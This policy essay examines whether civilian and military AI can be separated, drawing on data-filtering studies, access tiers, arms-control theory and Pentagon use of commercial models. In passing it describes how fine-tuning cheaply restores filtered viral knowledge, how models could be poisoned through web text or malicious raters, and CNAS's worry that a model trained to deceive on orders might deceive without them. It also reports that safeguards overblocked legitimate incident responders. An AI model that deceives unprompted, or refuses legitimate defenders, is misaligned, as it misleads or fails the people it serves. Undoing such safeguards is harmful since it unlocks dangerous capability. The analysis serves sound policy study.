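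On February 14, 2025, during the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute also formed a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, so some critics suspected that Kyle was trying to please Washington. But the institute had studied weapons and cyberattacks from the start, so the renaming changed its emphasis more than its work. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar change to the American institute four months later.

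The institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces, and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Like the NSA, GCHQ has a conflict of interest because it both protects networks and breaks into foreign ones, but Britain has at least put its main testing body outside GCHQ. How much the institute tells GCHQ about unreleased models is not public.

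Britain's agreements with the labs are memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. The government signed one with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute, mainly about using AI in public services, and another with OpenAI in July 2025 that also covered data centres and sharing technical information with the institute. A partnership with Google DeepMind followed that December and included joint safety research. None is a weapons contract. The Ministry of Defence buys military AI, and announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025, but it is not publicly known to have demanded that a frontier lab's contract allow any lawful use of its AI.

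Voluntary testing started slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading labs had not given the institute access to models before release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Labs have since let the institute test models with the safeguards off, which is how it obtained its published results on OpenAI's Astra models.

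The institute can offer the labs skilled testers and a judgement that the public is more likely to believe than a company's own. It neither buys weapons nor issues export licences, so a lab risks less by sharing an embarrassing result with it than with the Pentagon or the Commerce Department. This lack of power also means that a lab can stop cooperating whenever it likes.

Britain's access to AI models also depends on the US government. Lutnick's letter of June 12, read literally, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either of its new models to the British institute.

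## Can civilian and military AI be separated?

When Lutnick tried to keep two Claude models from foreign military intelligence, he also cut off everyone abroad who wanted help with a spreadsheet. The Chinese army, meanwhile, can take models that DeepSeek publishes for programmers and students and run them on its own networks. Both cases depend on separability, the degree to which people can develop, supply or control military uses of AI apart from civilian ones. The argument that AI has almost none goes like this:

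1. Militarily useful skills arise from general ability.
2. Developers cannot remove those skills without spoiling the model for civilians.
3. Outsiders cannot tell military use from civilian use.
4. So no control can reach one without the other.

The conclusion holds only if developers can neither remove the skill from a model nor recognise when customers are putting the model to military use, since either ability would be enough on its own. It is also an all-or-nothing claim, and a control that slightly inconveniences civilians but seriously hinders armies may be worth having even if it reaches both.

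### Do military skills come with general ability?

An AI model looking for security flaws reads code much as it would to fix a bug for a programmer. A model also uses the same skill to search 500 contracts for a lawyer as it does to tell an intelligence analyst which of 500 reports mention a missile battery. It is hard to see how a lab could improve the civilian skill in either case without also improving the military one.

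Protein design is different, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models on protein sequences, much as chatbots are trained on text, and withheld all viral proteins from some of them. They then had each model rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. If general ability were enough, a bigger model would rank mutations in viral proteins more accurately even without having trained on any.

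As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral data improved about 36 per cent as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered models did (the plausible range is 13 to 60 per cent). On other proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much. When the team removed only some families of virus from the training data, the models mostly kept their ability on the rest, so most of the ability came from particular data. These are small, specialised models, though, and a large general-purpose model trained on virology textbooks has other ways to learn about viruses.

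Some military skills may also depend on data that only armed forces have. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine who co-founded the start-up Smack Technologies, says commercial models cannot work out which munitions must be where, and at what second, to support a large raid. "There is no training set for World War Three," he told reporters, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026). Markoff sells an alternative and was describing the models of early 2026, but his general point is plausible. The premise, though strong for skills that civilians practise every day, is weaker for skills that need facts few civilians use.

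### Can a developer take the skills out?

The most direct way to keep a skill out of a model is to delete the relevant text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for material related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to find candidate documents, then a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples to decide which to drop. They needed the classifier because the word list alone would also have removed a lot of ordinary biology.

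The resulting models knew much less about the filtered subject but kept their general knowledge. They also resisted tampering better than models that had only learned to refuse. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can undo refusals, but O'Brien and colleagues needed up to 10,000 steps to restore what filtering had removed from a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

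Maiwald and colleagues found the same selectivity in proteins. Filtering lowered their largest model's agreement with the laboratory rankings by 0.124 on viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and left the score on other proteins almost unchanged. The filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one on non-viral proteins in a separate test of protein structure. Judging by these results, the second premise is false as a general claim, because a developer can remove a dangerous skill and keep most of the civilian value.

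The filter would, however, have hurt some of the people who work on the removed subject. The score dropped mainly for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where it fell by 0.342, compared with only 0.018 for the influenza family. The filtered model would therefore have been much less useful to an HIV researcher, while someone interested in flu would hardly have been hindered. One reason is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their scores had the most room to fall there.

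Filtering can also be undone once the weights are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered models on the missing viral data and recovered nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost $47 to $79. That figure leaves out the work of finding the data, but most viral sequences are public. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Because the cost rose with model size, they hope it will become an obstacle for much bigger models. If it rose only in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger would still cost under $8,000.

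A lab that keeps its weights private can keep its training-data filter effective by refusing to let customers fine-tune on data about viruses. But such a lab has other ways to stop misuse, and developers who publish their weights need a durable filter most. Even with a private model, a user may be able to get around the filter by pasting the missing knowledge into a prompt.

Nobody has shown that filtering works for software flaws, and it is not obvious what a developer would delete, since programmers have to know how attackers exploit careless code to avoid writing it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out single words and fragments instead of whole documents, and they admit that the method is hard to get right for dual-use information. For that information, developers care more about which abilities a given user can access than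 about what the model has learned. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could filter first and later train the model on the dual-use material for users who should have it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to get versions of a model with and without dangerous knowledge from a single training run. The method steers that knowledge into a chosen subset of the weights. The developer can then give trusted customers the whole model and delete that subset for everyone else. The two versions would be very close to military and civilian editions of one product. So far the evidence comes from small models, with Spanish or Wikipedia's biology articles standing in for weapons knowledge. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what people could do with them.

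### Can outsiders recognise military use?

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff tried to use AI to reconstruct an attack on the company's servers by OpenAI's test agents. They submitted a log of more than 17,000 events to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked it because it was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours a job that usually takes days.

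In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) concedes that the safeguards had a reason for restricting defenders, because the ability that lets a defender reconstruct an attack also lets an attacker build it. He wants qualified defenders to have full access under their own names, with a log of everything they do. He is the chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the rules he proposes.

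Ondrejka's proposal shows where the third premise goes too far. Nobody could have told from the text whether the person submitting those commands worked for Hugging Face, but a phone call to the company would have answered the question. A provider that knows its customers can often distinguish uses that look identical in the text. It will sometimes be wrong, as Ondrejka says, because intruders steal passwords and employees turn against their employers. It can also make these distinctions only if the requests pass through its own servers, which rules out published models and most classified networks.

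### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

A government that wants to limit a rival's military AI faces a harder version of the problem, because it must check what happens in buildings the rival controls. In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of why states agree to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. They rate each technology on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian activity. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is made, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors learn about things they did not come to inspect. Inspectors at a drone factory, for example, would also learn about batteries, motors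 and the other drones made there, while those at a uranium plant would learn mainly about uranium.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that an agreement needs intrusive inspections when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, but that such inspections expose too many secrets when the technology is widespread. They call the combination of these two conditions a "dead zone", because no level of inspection can catch cheating without exposing secrets. They checked the theory against 24 technologies, from early firearms to satellites.

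| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: limits agreed without inspections | Warships in 1922: limits agreed, with rivals relying on their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: limits agreed, with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: three rounds of talks failed |

Civilian and military uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles, unlike the space rockets, were in underground silos, so Washington stopped demanding inspections and the two sides reached a deal. Spacecraft became harder to classify once they could dock with satellites, because a craft that could repair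 a satellite could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

Arms control inspections are difficult for AI because military and civilian systems look alike and because AI is integrated into so much of the military's work. From outside, a data centre that serves a bank looks like one that serves an air force, and adapting a model from one customer to the other may take only a new prompt. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with a 1987 missile treaty, whose inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument exists for neural networks. By August 2026, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 per cent of the department's people, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications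 for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). A foreign inspector who could see those users' queries would learn about far more than weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in the dead zone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that opposes a race to superintelligence, applies their theory and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

This argument is about AI in general, and a treaty could cover something narrower, such as the size of training runs or the use of software to launch nuclear weapons. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit what others do with the technology instead of who has it, although a state could then respond only after the harm was done. The theory is also about rivals. The American government loses much less by inspecting an American lab, so the dead zone is a good reason to doubt a treaty with China on military AI but not domestic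 rules.

### Uranium, encryption and GPS

Governments have drawn lines through dual-use technologies before by restricting quality. Civilians got a weaker version and armed forces kept the stronger one.

Civilian and military uranium differ in their share of the isotope uranium-235, which inspectors can measure from a sample. The share is about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium, usually 3 to 5 per cent in power station fuel and around 90 per cent in a bomb. The same centrifuges produce both fuel and bomb material, and a country with reactor fuel has already done well over half the work of making bomb material, so the distinction is more useful for warning of a weapons programme than for preventing one. It has survived because it places almost no burden on civilian users, since power stations have no use for 90 per cent uranium.

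During much of the 1990s, the United States used key length to separate civilian from military encryption. American companies generally needed a licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. Officials could easily check a product's key length, and Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption at home and a weaker version abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. But others could do this too, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in about eight days using idle computers. Banks and online shops needed encryption as strong as armies did, and foreign programmers could supply it. The long dispute ended with the liberalisation of strong encryption (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024, *Mind the Gap*).

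The US government could separate civilian from military use of the Global Positioning System because it ran all the satellites. It broadcast an encrypted signal for the military and an open one for the public, to which it deliberately added errors that put civilian receivers off by as much as 100 metres. But a ground station at a known location could measure the error and broadcast a correction, and the US Coast Guard was soon doing this for ships. In the Gulf War of 1991, the military had to switch the errors off for a time because its own troops were carrying civilian receivers. The military was also learning to jam the open signal over a single battlefield, which would deny it to an enemy without making it less accurate for civilians elsewhere.

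President Bill Clinton's administration dropped most of the encryption limits in January 2000 and the deliberate GPS errors that May. In both cases, civilians badly wanted the restricted capability, and anyone determined could already get it through a cheap workaround. AI looks more like these two technologies than like uranium. A hospital defending its network and a spy trying to break into one both want the model that is best at finding software flaws. The closest equivalent to a uranium enrichment level is the amount of computation used to train a model, which President Biden's 2023 executive order used as a threshold. Khlaaf and colleagues object that this is a poor guide to what a model can do, since developers have matched large models using much less computation.

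### Six places to draw a line

An AI system passes through several hands before it affects a battle, and at each stage someone has a chance to separate uses.

#### Chips

An advanced chip does the same arithmetic for a weather forecast as for a war game, so rules on chips can restrict how many are sold, to whom and where, but not what they are used for. Such rules benefit greatly from a concentrated supply chain. Belfield points out that many steps in the chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes a registry that numbers every advanced chip and records who holds it, along with random audits.

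In one idea he describes, an auditor would send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes security cameras and checks of a building's design for hidden rooms. The main weakness, it notes, is that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from military sites, because a country will not admit inspectors who might see something else there. Even if a system of this kind worked perfectly, it would limit how much AI a country has but not what the country uses it for.

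#### Weights

A school and an army can use the same model weights. While the weights are private, the company can see who uses the model, and governments can inspect how the weights are secured. Neither check is possible for copies people download after the weights are published.

Khlaaf and colleagues consider restrictions on weights futile because an attacker can extract much of a model by querying it, a method called distillation. That overstates the case, since distillation copies only part of a model's ability, at some cost, while a stolen file gives the thief all of it at once. Anyone with a copy of published weights can run the model without its developer, which makes the weights both hard to control and attractive to a defence ministry. Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that a government holding the weights does not depend on a supplier's policies or solvency.

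#### Fine-tuned versions

At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon began offering special versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its three million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). They are called ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government (TechRadar, *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*).

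A lab can give soldiers a model that behaves differently from the public one, and both the lab and the buyer can test the difference. But the two models start from the same base, so they share most of its abilities and faults. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that attacks which work on one model often transfer to others, and so may get past any protections added by fine-tuning. Further training can also cheaply restore an ability that a developer has removed, as the protein experiments showed. The buyer also has to trust whoever does the retraining, an argument the Pentagon made successfully against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

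#### Safeguards and access tiers

A company can keep one model and decide how much of it each customer may use, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a way to build this division into the model itself. In training, a special marker accompanies the hazardous material, and the model learns to answer hazardous questions only when the marker is present. The provider's system puts the marker at the start of the model's reply, where customers can't write, and the model refuses if a customer pastes the marker into a question.

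The company checks users' identities and keeps logs that let an auditor check the company. This kind of line depends on who the user is rather than on the content, so it can separate an incident responder from an intruder. It fails when someone lies, steals a password or finds a jailbreak. It fails completely when someone obtains the model's weights, because they can then set the marker that identifies a user as verified.

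#### Contracts

Lawyers can write distinctions between civilian and military uses into a contract even when engineers can't build them into a model. But when the model runs on a classified network, only the customer who promised to respect those distinctions can monitor how it is used.

Contract terms that limit where a model runs are easier to check than terms that limit what it is used for. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, said that the company's contract allows its models to run only in the cloud. According to Defense One, she argued that this keeps them out of weapons that steer themselves, because those weapons need a model on board. The restriction doesn't prevent a model in a data centre from choosing a weapon's targets.

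#### The finished weapon

A drone with a warhead is plainly military, whatever software it carries. Export law already covers munitions, and armed forces already test weapons before they use them. But in an interview reposted by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said the Pentagon had halved the office responsible for operational testing, and that proper tests usually take much longer than the schedules in the July 2025 AI contracts allow.

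The most important AI in a war may also never be part of a weapon. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American commanders used Claude, through Palantir's Maven software, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Every missile fired that day could have passed its tests and still hit the wrong target if the list was mistaken.

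### Software flaws, targeting and proteins

How much each of these lines achieves depends on the use. The table applies them to the three examples.

| Layer | Finding software flaws | Summarising intelligence for targeting | Designing proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Little help, since one attack can cost under $200 to run | Little help, since summaries need modest computing | Little help, since specialised models are small |
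| Weights | Works until someone steals, copies or publishes them | Can keep a model from foreign armies, not from one's own | Seldom available, since developers usually publish |
| Fine-tuned versions | Removing the skill would hurt programmers | Can give officers a model with different refusals | Filtering works until someone retrains the model |
| Access tiers | Vetted defenders get more than the public | The army is itself the vetted customer | Work only for models on a company's servers |
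| Contracts | Bind honest customers | Can demand human review, but the army checks itself | Bind laboratories, not anonymous users |
| Finished weapon | No object to inspect before an attack | Covers the missile, not the target list | Covers the pathogen, which someone still has to make |

For software flaws, access tiers are the most useful way to separate civilian from military AI. But they make access harder for civilians without an employer to vouch for them, such as independent researchers, and for foreigners whom an American company can't easily vet. Some will turn to open-weight models instead, as Hugging Face did.

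Targeting is an unusual case because the provider and the government both know that the user is a military officer at Central Command. But nobody independent can see how the officer uses the summaries. Keeping military AI apart from civilian AI would not solve this problem, which is one of oversight inside the state.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to protein models or to the data needed to train them for dangerous work, and these are the best places to draw a line. Since their models learned so little about viruses from other proteins, withholding data on a few especially dangerous families could help somewhat without hindering the rest of biology much. This would help most with data that are not yet public.

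The argument that civilian and military AI can't be separated therefore holds for chips and published weights, because controls on them affect armies and civilians alike. It doesn't hold when a company keeps a model on its own servers and checks who its customers are, though this exception lasts only until someone publishes an equally good model.

### The case for separate military models

One response is to build separate civilian and military AI systems instead of trying to divide a shared product. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, made this case in October 2024. They thought the debate about nuclear and biological weapons had distracted people from how armies were already using AI for surveillance, reconnaissance and target selection.

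Critics of the military use of commercial AI models worry first about personal data. Labs train these models on enormous quantities of web text, including facts about private individuals. The models link data that companies gathered for advertising to military target lists, and adversaries can query the same models and use them against the people whose data went in. The critics also worry about sabotage. Someone can plant text designed to corrupt a model on web pages that a lab is likely to collect, or take a job rating a model's answers and rate them maliciously. Makers of military equipment have to trace every part to its source, but no lab can do this for text from millions of websites and ratings from a scattered workforce.

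Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military systems from commercial models. The AI Now Institute has stressed that this would be very different from present practice, in which companies offer the military access to models already trained on commercial data. Khlaaf and colleagues ask governments to assess whether anyone can build a purely military model without commercial sources, but they do not say that such a model would be good. They admit that it would still make mistakes and that an enemy who saw its answers could still extract data from it.

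CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) gives a reason, unrelated to data, to train military models separately. Labs mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while officers need a system that withholds secrets from people without clearance, helps to deceive an enemy and supports the use of force. Removing refusals from a civilian model does not teach it when deception is authorised. A model that learns to deceive on orders may also begin to deceive without them. Training a separate military model could at least keep such behaviour away from the public.

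The obvious objection to separating military from civilian AI is cost. Grogan cites Amodei's 2024 forecast that a single frontier training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon's prototype awards to the four labs were worth at most $200 million each. Companies can spend billions on training because they sell the resulting models to millions of customers, while a model built for one customer would have no other income. Grogan thinks the forecast was wrong, that open-weight models have caught up with the frontier, and that commercial AI and a secret national security branch will permanently diverge. He relies heavily on the reported cost of less than $6 million for DeepSeek's R1 model. But cheap models that trail the leaders by some months do not show that a military could build a leading model cheaply.

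The more serious objection is that a separate military model would be less capable. General ability seems to come from training on a vast range of material, most of it civilian, and an army that refused this material would give up much of what makes the models useful. It would also have to keep up with the frontier. Emil Michael objected to relying on a single commercial model because it might fall behind, and that risk would be permanent with a purely military one. He told Vincent and other reporters that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. They have that choice only because the companies compete for civilian customers.

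Even moving between commercial models is difficult. In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude. Michael had said the change had "been great", but he was defending his own decision.

Large AI models need a data centre, and soldiers near an enemy often lose their connection to one. Data centres can also be attacked, and Iran has already struck one of Amazon's in Bahrain. Sherman Williams, an investor in defence start-ups, argues that a model "85% as capable" that runs on a bad network is better than GPT-5 in a data centre nobody can reach. Smack Technologies has raised $32 million for models trained on military data, including some for remote battlefields, and the US Army has started Project Aria to develop AI for its own operational problems.

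These efforts are not fully separate from civilian AI. Many of the start-ups adapt open-source models for classified work, and Williams says they are not competing with OpenAI on training. The adapted models retain the personal data and any poisoned text in the originals. Ondrejka adds that the best freely available models increasingly come from China, which makes them an awkward foundation for an American military system. He wants the government to help pay for American ones, which would also be civilian products that anyone could download.

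A small model for one task, such as scheduling aircraft repairs, could probably meet Khlaaf and colleagues' standard, because an armed force can collect and trace the data itself. For a system that reads foreign newspapers, intercepted messages and engineering reports, the military would have to accept either a commercial base model whose data it can't trace or a much weaker tool. Knowing where a model's data came from also wouldn't let the buyer predict how the model will behave. CNAS cites a timing error in a Patriot battery that let an Iraqi missile through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace that kind of error through the code, but they can't do this with a neural network, even one that the army trained on its own records.
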